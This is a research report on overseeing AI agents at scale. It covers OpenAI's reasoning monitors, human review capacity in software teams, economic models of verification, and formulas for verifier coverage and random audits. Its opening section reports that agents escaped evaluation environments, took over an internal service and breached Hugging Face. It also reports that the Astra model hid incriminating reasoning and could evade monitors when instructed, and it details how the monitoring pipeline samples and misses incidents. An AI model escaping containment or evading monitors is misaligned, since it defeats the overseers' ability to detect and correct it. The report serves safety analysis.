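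But running the monitors might not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July staff shut down an internal service after finding that agents had taken it over. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out again on 8 July.

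In its August report, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the reasoning in all workloads where a model is connected to tools. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In September, OpenAI added monitoring to all tool-using work by outside customers' GPT-6 Astra agents, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

By 29 October, when the company published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), its monitors covered all internal Codex use and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra. They covered most workloads for other models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This coverage fell just short of the August goal. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from 18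 November, presents monitoring as one safeguard alongside alignment training, isolated environments and blocking.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes screen the activity first, and a model reviews whatever they flag. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads more of the record and can run code before the system alerts a person. The reviewer also gets a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. That sample has a 5% chance of including any given incident the probes missed, but about a 95% chance of including at least one of 60 similar incidents. Internal Codex use and the most advanced training runs skip the probes, so the reviewer sees all of that activity.

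OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July incident. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of this replay is public. OpenAI had also studied the incident before improving the monitors, and a replay cannot show whether staff would have acted on the alert.

A real case from September is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But one success doesn't show how many incidents the monitors miss. OpenAI says it uses simulated attacks and audits of ordinary activity, which can help estimate the miss rate. Until that rate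 is known, the share of runs that OpenAI monitors is only an upper limit on its coverage of behaviour.

False alarms are the other difficulty at this scale. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that detecting misbehaviour in one record is different from raising useful alerts across millions. Suppose 100 of a million runs contain a serious violation. A monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless runs would raise about 1,090 alerts, of which only about 8% would be real. Agents that investigate the alerts can filter out many of the false ones, but may also dismiss some real ones.

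Public sources on other agent systems more often describe how actions are recorded than how they can be stopped. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. It found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37 of them, of points where someone could intervene in six, and of independent validation in four. The sources are not a representative sample, and companies may have controls that they don't describe publicly.

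### Astra's less readable reasoning

While OpenAI was extending its monitoring, one of the main sources of evidence, the model's chain of thought, became less informative. The documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its chain of thought compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to mention incriminating information in its reasoning. When instructed to avoid detection in tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

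OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could be because Astra behaved better or because its reasoning revealed less. Astra was also better at staying within its permissions in OpenAI's other evaluations, so hidden misbehaviour is less likely to explain the whole drop. The company still concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning.

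Astra's design has made the experts' disagreement about internal reasoning more urgent. It uses a looped transformer, a network that passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

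## Human review capacity and the verifiable share

Tests, model judges and monitors all leave some cases for people to decide. How many cases people can review, and how many mistakes they catch, therefore limits how much work an organisation can safely give to agents.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

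The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up much of the difference with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
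| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment still rose about 1.7-fold, mostly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines. If the average length grew at the same rate, each reviewer faced about 3.5 times as many lines of code.

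None of this caused an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. Developers followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features.

The lost human reviews may have caught few faults that automated review would miss. But these measures are also crude. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the review that decides what merges has become more lenient, and nobody reverses a change because of a fault they haven't noticed. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, some of them for poor style, which rarely leads anyone to reverse a change. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

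The company was also close to a best case, with many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools. Its developers chose when to start using AI, so the study cannot give the exact size of the effect. Its main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output 1.46-fold. It uses this estimate rather than the 2.09 figure because the latter also includes changes that affected the whole company.

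After the first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, possibly because the agents' pull requests were more limited in scope. Both results could be right, since only the first comparison adjusts for size. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically, which shortened the wait for human review.

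### Approvals that may mean little

When a reviewer approves a change without comment, the record doesn't show whether they read it carefully or at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops paying attention. They also cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Asking people to approve more actions could therefore make each approval weaker evidence of careful review.

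*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. The rate was about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI and typically eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for it.

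The rate was much lower for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests they run many agents at once. It fell below 30% overall, and to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can explain at most the decline since then.

In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that combined human and AI work closed without an explicit review. About two thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing. In these pull requests, contributors with little ownership got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, while the opposite was true for work done by people alone.

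Automated code review may not reduce developers' workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89% of surveyed developers checked whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid, which takes time. The survey found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more pull requests, but this may be because teams with the most work are the most likely to adopt it.

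*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) followed projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Pull requests from people merged faster when Copilot had reviewed them. People submitted more pull requests at first, but later fewer than in comparable projects. Pull requests from bots grew in number and size, so reviewing them probably took up some of the capacity that automated review had freed.

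### Three tests of human checking

Even people who try to check an agent's work miss many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows its user a record of each step. Each study had 12 participants, who were recruited from a large technology company in at least the first two studies.

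In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any time. Of the 31 finished attempts, 16 had a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The agent could not find the youth price in six attempts and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer.

Some participants did not mind small errors. One noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and thought that was good enough. Others changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing the result, so a checklist written beforehand could not have fully captured their criteria.

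The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a text with citations linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
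|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the process, which may be why it did worst of the summaries. But each summary came with different tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

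Even the best result would be too low for many uses. Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 answers are wrong, and a reviewer accepts every right answer and 35% of the wrong ones. About 13% of the accepted answers would be wrong, well above a 5% tolerance.

The third study tested a new interface based on the specification. Participants found errors faster than with the original interface (Hedges' g = −0.65, where g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations), but their accuracy was about the same (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With 12 participants, the study was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The higher confidence is still a concern, because people who feel sure of an answer have less reason to check it again.

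### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu's *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats human checking as the main limit on how much value agents can create. Their model arranges all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and gives each task i two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K combines computing power with the knowledge that agents can use, w is an expert's wage, and S is the stock of human experience. The feedback time t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. It might be milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment. The model counts this whole period because whoever approves the work remains responsible until the outcome is known, even if reading the work took only an hour.

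In a hypothetical example, an expert costs $100 an hour, the feedback time is four hours and S is 2, so verification costs $100 × 4 / 2 = $200. An organisation willing to pay up to $250 would buy the check. If S fell to 1.5, the cost would rise to about $267, which is more than the organisation would pay.

Catalini and colleagues call a task cheap to automate if an agent costs less than the wage, and affordable to verify if checking costs less than the verification budget, B. This gives four zones:

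| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. Firms will also use agents in the runaway risk zone when they expect to gain more from automation than to lose from mistakes. Customers or the public may bear part of the loss.

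The budget depends on law as well as technology. A bank facing large penalties might pay for a check that a company with no liability would skip. Strict liability or compulsory insurance can therefore raise the verifiable share even if the checks themselves don't improve. Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to spend too little on verification by default, because the tools and knowledge one firm develops partly benefit others.

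### Why the share might fall

The paper's formula defines the verifiable share as a share of all tasks, but its discussion often treats it as a share of the work agents actually do. These two shares can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are 100 tasks, agents can cheaply do 40, and people can affordably check 30 of those. The verifiable share is then 30% of all tasks, or 75% of the tasks agents can do. If agents learn to do 80 tasks, of which people can check 45, the share rises to 45% of all tasks but falls to 56% of the tasks agents can do. The number of unchecked tasks rises from 10 to 35.

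The second version is closer to oversight coverage. It falls whenever agents' new tasks are harder to check than their existing ones. The first version can fall only if human checking becomes more expensive or budgets shrink, so cheaper automation alone cannot lower it.

The model's main reason for expecting checking to become more expensive is that experience comes from doing the work. Experience grows with time spent on measurable work and on practice, and a fraction d of it fades in each period. Over time it settles at:

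S = (time on measurable work + time on practice) / d

If agents halved the time people spent on such work and nobody replaced the lost time with practice, S would eventually halve too. The check in the earlier example would then cost $400.

This result follows from the equations, which make two strong assumptions. The first is that people do less of the work as agents do more, and that training does not make up for it. The second is that reviewers learn nothing from reviewing, since the equation for experience leaves out time spent on steering and verification. A senior engineer who reads hundreds of changes made by agents may well learn something from them. If so, experience would fall more slowly, or perhaps not at all.

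The paper also treats wages inconsistently. The formal result holds wages fixed, so checking becomes more expensive as experience falls. Elsewhere the paper suggests that experts' wages rise faster than their experience. A more experienced expert would then cost more per check, and under the same formula checking would become cheaper as experience falls. The conflict seems to arise because S stands for one expert's experience in one place and the whole economy's in another. A general shortage of experts could raise wages and restore the original conclusion, but the core model does not calculate how wages respond.

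The paper also argues that agents' output will grow so much faster than human oversight that the verifiable share will eventually fall to zero. That conclusion does not follow from the formula, which compares the cost of checking a task with a budget and does not include the number of tasks. If people keep enough experience to check some kinds of work within the budget, the share stays above zero. A shortage of reviewers is a real problem, as the software company found, but the formula would need a limit on reviewers' total time to account for it.

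### When machines do the checking

Firms can also pay for machine checking. Catalini and colleagues include this by taking whichever check is cheaper:

cost to verify = min(w × t / S, ξ / K)

Here ξ is the amount of computing a check needs. As K grows, the cost of machine checking falls towards zero. If the budget is $100, a task that costs $200 for a human to check is in the runaway risk zone, and a $50 machine check moves it to the safe industrial zone.

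The move may not be real, because the formula compares what the two checks cost but not how often they are right. The measured share could therefore stay level or rise while the work got worse. Oversight coverage avoids this problem by counting only work where the verifier's errors stay within the tolerance.

The paper makes the stronger claim that machine checking can actively reduce reliability. It uses a measure of alignment, τ, which is 1 when agents do exactly what people intended and 0 when they don't do so at all. With constant conditions, alignment settles at:

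τ = T / (T + ηG)

T is the time people spend steering and verifying, and η is how readily agents drift from what people want. G is the measurability gap, the share of tasks that agents can cheaply do minus the share that people can affordably verify, or zero if the difference is negative. When machines check other machines, the model multiplies η by a penalty, κ, for the blind spots they share.

The result depends on the size of the penalty, κ. Suppose T is 0.2, η is 0.5 and G is 0.4, which gives an alignment of 0.5. If machine checking then cuts the measured gap to 0.1, alignment rises to 0.67 with a penalty of 2, stays at 0.5 with a penalty of 4, and falls to 0.29 with a penalty of 10. Catalini and colleagues assume that κ is much greater than 1 but do not derive a value for it.

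It is also unclear which gap G represents in the equation. If G is the measured gap, it would fall to zero once machine checking became affordable for every task, and the equation would give perfect alignment whatever the penalty, which is plainly not the intended result. If G is the gap that human checking alone would leave, any penalty above 1 makes a machine check worse than no check.

Measured correlations between models do not support that on their own. In the earlier calculation from Hossain and colleagues' data, a second leading model still caught some of the wrong work that the first had passed. A correlated check can do harm if people trust it and stop checking, which would lower T in the equation. The decline in human comments at He's company fits this pattern, though the company's quality measures showed no resulting harm.

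These are the model's main conclusions and what each depends on:

| Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents will be able to do almost every task cheaply | Follows from assuming that growth in K lowers the cost of every task without limit |
| The verifiable share cannot exceed the share of tasks that someone can affordably check | True by definition |
| Human experience will decline | Follows if people do less of the work, don't practise enough and learn nothing from reviewing |
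| The verifiable share will fall | Follows from declining experience if wages, budgets and feedback times stay the same |
| Machine checking will reduce true reliability | Depends on the assumed penalty |

The model therefore shows how verification could fall behind, but it can't establish that this will happen. Its central assumption is that more computing lowers the cost of the work but not the cost of human checking. In the paper, better tools can shorten feedback times and help people check more in an hour, but they require a separate investment that society may or may not make.

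### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in 2025 that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. Catalini and colleagues accept a version of this. People can use an AI-written mathematical proof or a predicted protein structure without knowing how the model found it, if they can verify it. The paper contrasts this "easy verification" with cases such as thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could establish its long-term effects.

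As the protein example shows, a result can be easier to check than to understand and still be harder to check than to produce. Confirming a predicted structure can take a laboratory experiment, while a model may predict it in minutes.

The advantage also shrinks when agents do the work. If a task takes a person ten hours to do and one hour to check, one reviewer can keep up with ten people. If each person uses agents to produce ten times as much, that reviewer can keep up with only one of them. A tenfold advantage disappears after output doubles a little more than three times, and Anthropic's merges per day have already grown more than tenfold. To keep up with growing output, human reviewers would have to keep getting faster, or a growing share of checking would have to be automated.

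Two papers give reasons to think that checking can take less effort. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) notes that work that is hard to verify only because nobody has invested in tools for evaluating it should become easier to verify as the tools improve. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that the effort of checking a scientific paper depends partly on how its author presents the argument. An author who organises the evidence once saves time for every later reader. Agents could do this routinely, for instance by linking each figure in a report to the spreadsheet cell it came from. The model's feedback time would then fall as agents improved.

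*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that verification can be accurate, hard to fool and much less work than the task itself only where formal rules decide the answer, as in proofs, running programs and games. Elsewhere, human raters and model judges stop being reliable when an agent trains hard enough against them.

In its simulation of picking the best of many attempts, a verifier whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gets only half the improvement of a perfect verifier, however many attempts there are to choose from. Such a verifier can still be useful outside formal fields, especially where nobody trains the agent against it. An organisation may also be able to make part of a task, such as the arithmetic in a financial report, checkable by a program.

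### The supply of future reviewers

Junior employees traditionally learn by doing simpler work, which is often the easiest to automate. If companies stop hiring juniors to do it, fewer people may gain the expertise to judge agents' work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

The main evidence is a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which the paper cites. The study found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to others in the occupations most exposed to AI. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where they mostly use it to assist their work.

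These figures show fewer young people in such jobs, but not that those who remain learn less or that there will be too few reviewers in ten years. A recent fall in junior hiring also cannot explain the current shortage of senior reviewers, who started their careers long before agents existed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers was still growing, but more slowly than the number of changes.

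There is some evidence about the next step, the loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues review studies in which people who relied on automated systems became less vigilant and thought less critically, and beginners could fail to build the skills needed to notice mistakes. They connect this to what Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Catalini and colleagues cite a similar problem in surgery, where the use of robots meant that trainees had to pick up essential skills outside their normal training.

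Even experts who keep their skills may help to automate their own jobs, because their corrections to an agent's work can become training data for the next agent. The paper calls this the "codifier's curse". But the same data can also improve verifiers. Scout, the small model that chose well among attempts at command-line tasks, learned from annotated failures. The corrections could therefore make both the work and the checking cheaper, and the paper's model alone doesn't show which effect would be larger.

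Practice could replace some of the lost experience. Catalini and colleagues propose realistic simulations in which AI gives learners cases that rarely come up at work. In their equation, an hour of practice counts as much as an hour of work, although a fuller version of the model discounts less realistic practice. Companies could test whether such training works by asking people who learned with agents and people who learned without them to find known errors in the same finished work.

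## Calculating coverage as agents and verifiers improve

People can review only part of what agents produce, so an organisation has to decide which results it can release after only an automated check. That decision depends on how often the agent is right and how often the verifier is wrong.

### Errors in accepted work

If a is the share of runs that are right, f the verifier's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate, then:

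error among accepted work = (1 − a)f / ((1 − a)f + a(1 − r))

The formula divides wrong runs that pass by all runs that pass. With f and r both at 10%, the error rate is 10% for an agent that is right half the time and 2.7% for one that is right 80% of the time. To reach 1% with the weaker agent, f would have to fall to about 0.9%.

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so a verifier can be good enough for short tasks and not for long ones. The agent used as an example earlier had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. If its verifier rejects 10% of right results, these are the highest false acceptance rates that two tolerances allow:

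| Task length | Agent's success rate | Highest f for 5% errors | Highest f for 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 95% | 90% | 17% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% | 19% | 3.6% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 96 hours | 20% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

On nine-minute tasks the agent already meets the 5% tolerance, so a nearly useless check is enough. The share of failed work that the check can be allowed to accept then falls by about 37% with each doubling of task length. The check therefore has to be strictest on tasks near or beyond the agent's horizon, which also produce the longest records to check.

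The formula assumes one attempt per task, and retries can raise the error rate a lot. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks, always fails on the other half, and gets up to five attempts at each. With f and r at 10%, about 41% of the tasks it always fails eventually produce an accepted result, and the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 10% to 29%.

### An illustrative model

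The model below is an illustration rather than a forecast. It uses three quantities:

- H is the agent's 50% horizon.
- V is the longest task that the verifier can check within the organisation's tolerance.
- q is the share of work with a checkable outcome.

It also needs the lengths of the tasks that people delegate. Suppose the median task is a quarter of H, and lengths follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of doublings. With a standard deviation of two doublings, about two thirds of tasks fall between H/16 and H. Then:

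coverage = q × Φ((log₂(V/H) + 2) / 2)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre. When V equals H, V is two doublings, or one standard deviation, above the median task, and Φ(1) is 84%.

Suppose V equals H at the start, every outcome is checkable (q = 1), and H doubles every four months, a little slower than METR's latest estimate. The number of tasks also grows from 1,000 to 9,000 a week. Coverage after two years depends on how fast V doubles:

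| | V compared with H | Share of tasks covered | Share of hours covered | Tasks a week needing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Equal | 84% | 35% | about 160 |
| V doubles every 6 months | A quarter | 50% | 8% | 4,500 |
| V doubles every 4 months | Equal | 84% | 35% | 1,430 |
| V doubles every 3 months | Four times | 98% | 73% | 205 |

Coverage is much lower when measured in hours because the tasks that people must review are the longest. Even when V keeps up with H exactly, people have nine times as many tasks to review as before, and each task is much longer.

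If people can review R tasks a week and agents complete N, coverage has to be at least 1 − R/N. A team that can review 160 tasks a week needs 84% coverage when agents complete 1,000 and 98.2% when they complete 9,000. To reach 98.2% in two years, V would have to double about every 2.9 months. Even this rate assumes that larger tasks take no longer to review.

No improvement in V can raise coverage above q. If 60% of work has a checkable outcome, at least 3,600 of the 9,000 tasks need human review. In the model, q is the same for tasks of all lengths, but long projects are more likely to include a decision that no program can assess, so q may fall as H grows.

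The results also depend heavily on the assumption that people delegate longer tasks as soon as agents can attempt them. If people kept delegating tasks of the same length as at the start, coverage would exceed 99% after two years, even with V doubling every six months. An organisation therefore has some control over its coverage, but keeping tasks short would mean giving up much of what better agents could do.

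### How error rates determine V

V depends on the agent as well as the verifier, because a more reliable agent leaves fewer mistakes to catch. Combining the accepted-error formula with the agent's success curve gives:

log₂(V/H) = −(1/b) × ln(f(1 − α) / (α(1 − r)))

Here α is the tolerance and b is the steepness of the success curve, about 0.46 for the example agent. With α at 5% and q at 1, this gives the following results for two measured pairs of error rates and one assumed pair:

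| Verifier | f | r | V | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge on WebArena | 24% | 11% | H/12 | 22% |
| Assumed verifier | 10% | 10% | H/3 | 58% |
| Sauron on inserted faults | 3% | 2% | 2.2 × H | 94% |

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built and tested an investigating verifier called Sauron. One model searches the agent's record and the final files, and proposes claims with their sources. A separate check compares each claim with its source, and Sauron accepts a verdict only if the confirmed claims support it. The researchers inserted 637 faults into records of a personal assistant's work and paired each with a clean version. Sauron found 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions.

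The 94% is probably too optimistic for everyday use, since agents' own mistakes may be harder to find than inserted ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so 22% may be too pessimistic for newer judges. Both examples apply error rates from office and web tasks to a different agent's success curve. Still, they show that starting with V equal to H is generous, because it requires a false acceptance rate of only 4.7% on tasks the agent fails half the time.

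If a verifier's error rates stayed the same at every task length, V would grow at the same rate as H. In this model, verification falls behind only if the verifier gets less accurate on longer or more sophisticated work. For V to double every six months while H doubles every four, the false acceptance rate at V would have to rise from 4.7% to about 12% as the tasks became 16 times longer. For V to double every three months, that rate would have to fall to 1.9% as the tasks became 256 times longer.

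Current evidence seems to fit the slower scenario better. OSReward's judges approved a much larger share of wrong work on longer records, although they received only the last few screenshots.

### Comparing ways to raise coverage

Suppose an organisation starts with f and r at 10%, a 5% tolerance and q at 0.8. Its coverage is 46%. The same formulas show what different changes would achieve:

| Change | New coverage |
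|---|---|
| Halve false acceptance to 5% | 66% |
| Double V by handling long records better | 60% |
| Add a second leading model as a check | 60% |
| Raise q from 0.8 to 0.9 with clearer specifications | 52% |
| Halve false rejection to 5% | 48% |
| Split every task in two, with a 2.5% tolerance for each half | 37% |

Reducing false acceptance helps most here. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents one way to do this, called OSVerify. One model divides a mathematical solution into ever smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each. Another model then checks whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Judging a specific objection was much easier than judging a whole solution.

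When rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions, repeated voting by one open-weight model accepted 62% of invalid solutions to Putnam competition problems. OSVerify accepted 30%, which fell to 10% after the researchers trained the model that checks its objections. On research-level problems, the three rates were 64%, 42% and 38%. The researchers used the test problems themselves to choose the thresholds that met the 5% limit, so thresholds chosen in advance might do worse.

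Such a verifier can save work even where nothing it passes is safe to accept unread. Nie and colleagues calculate the number of reviews people must do for each valid result they find:

reviews per valid result = 1 + (1 − a)f / (a(1 − r))

Suppose 5% of solutions are valid and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of those (r). Lowering f, the share of wrong solutions that pass, from 62% to 10% then reduces the average number of human reviews needed to find a valid solution from about 13 to three. Two thirds of the solutions that pass are still wrong, but the verifier has correctly rejected 90% of all wrong solutions. The coverage model doesn't count these rejections on tasks longer than V.

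Cheaper verification can raise coverage by letting an organisation afford a second check. The 60% in the table is based on the correlation of 0.56 measured between leading models, and on the assumption that it also applies to false rejections. The gain would be larger if the two checks' mistakes were independent.

Clearer specifications matter more once V is long. If V were four times H and q were 0.8, coverage would be 78%. Increasing V further could add at most two points, while raising q to 0.9 would add ten. Raising q involves writing down, before the agent starts, what an acceptable result must contain, and keeping the sources and intermediate files that a verifier needs.

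Splitting tasks lowers coverage in the table because either accepted half may contain an error. If errors in the two halves are independent, the error rate in each half can be at most about 2.5% to keep the whole within 5%. With ten parts, the limit for each is about 0.5%. Splitting therefore helps only if the parts are easier to check than the whole, or if finding an error early prevents later ones.

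Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, calculate how far apart intermediate checks can be. If each step is right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were right, the longest stretch that stays entirely right with probability τ is:

L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With p at 95% and τ at 50%, this gives 13 steps. A 100-step task then needs eight checks. If each check corrects 99% of the errors that reach it, the chance that at least one check leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%.

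A single check at the end would leave an error less than 1% of the time if it also corrected 99%. But correcting 100 steps is probably harder than correcting 13. If the final check corrected less than about 96%, the bound on risk would be lower with the eight smaller checks. A check at the end also comes too late to stop an irreversible action, so Li and colleagues recommend separate checks before such actions.

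### The cost of automated checks

Sanayei and colleagues measured the cost of checking 100 long runs by a personal assistant. The median run had 53 recorded events, and each had an average of 26 criteria. All five verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 combines the share of unmet criteria that a verifier finds with the share of its objections that are right, and 1 is perfect:

| Verifier | Cost per run | F1 |
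|---|---|---|
| Autorubric, which reads only the response | $0.76 | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | $2.35 | 0.52 |
| Sauron | $2.98 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | $3.88 | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | $20.58 | 0.92 |

Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. Sauron costs less than Gandalf partly because it retrieves only the passages it needs and checks related criteria together.

Checking 9,000 runs a week at $3 each would cost about $27,000. Having an expert review each run for an hour, at an assumed $100 an hour, would bring the total to $900,000. Week-long projects would leave much longer records, so checking each one would probably cost more than $3.

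Other studies report costs in tokens:

- Agents with built-in planning and verification steps used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without them in *The Verifier Tax* (2026).
- Generating tests took an average of 244,000 tokens per coding task in *LatentSift* (2026), and a single verifier call took roughly 19,000 to 52,000. Filtering out weak candidates before the final check cut verification tokens by 49% for one agent.
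- Writing verifiers for 58 tasks took *Veritas* 97 million input tokens, or about 1.7 million per task, though more than 90% came from a cache, which usually makes them cheaper. An organisation can reuse such a verifier on many attempts at the same task.

Another way to reduce cost is to check only the critical steps. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) samples and scores alternative actions at those steps, whereas choosing among n complete attempts multiplies the agent's own cost by n.

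Showing that a verifier is good enough can cost far more than running it. Cho and Sun spent $317 on model calls for nearly 8,900 financial questions, with ten rounds of answers and checks for each. At five minutes each and $100 an hour, 5,000 expert evaluations would cost about $42,000.

### What random audits can establish

Cho and Sun tried to avoid expert evaluations by trusting only consistently high verifier scores. When they released an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95, they automated 77% of tasks, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong, above the 5% tolerance. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores met the tolerance but automated only 1.3% of tasks.

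An organisation can instead have experts check a random sample of the work that the verifier accepts. If they find no errors in n results, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 clean results, the limit is about 1%. A 5% limit requires 59 clean results, and a 0.1% limit requires about 3,000. These numbers hardly depend on the total number of results, so 300 clean audits give about the same limit for 9,000 results as for 90,000. The limit assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only two thirds of errors, 300 apparently clean results support a limit of about 1.5%.

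A good verifier can still fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. The organisation then needs a larger sample to show that the rate is below 1%.

Approving automation takes more evidence when the true error rate is closer to the tolerance. In Cho and Sun's simulations, approving a target level of automation took 600 evaluations when the error rate was five percentage points below the tolerance and 16,300 when it was one point below. On a set of harder financial questions, a rule with a measured error rate of only 1.5% was never approved at a 5% tolerance, even with 800 evaluations. At a 10% tolerance, it was approved in 22 of 30 trials. People will therefore keep reviewing some work that the verifier is good enough to check, because there isn't enough evidence to approve automating it.

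Random audits measure the error rate but remove few errors, because an audit of 5% of results finds only about 5% of the mistakes. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines audits with targeted review. People check every result below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. When they find an error above the threshold, the threshold rises sharply, because that error stands for many others that nobody checked. It falls slightly when they find an error below it.

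Over time, this keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target, even if the agent changes or the confidence scores are poor. When the scores are informative, it also needs much less review than random auditing, which must check 90% of the work to catch 90% of errors. In tests on safety judgments, interview coding and data labelling, the share of errors that escaped was mostly close to the target, though it was slightly above it in some runs.

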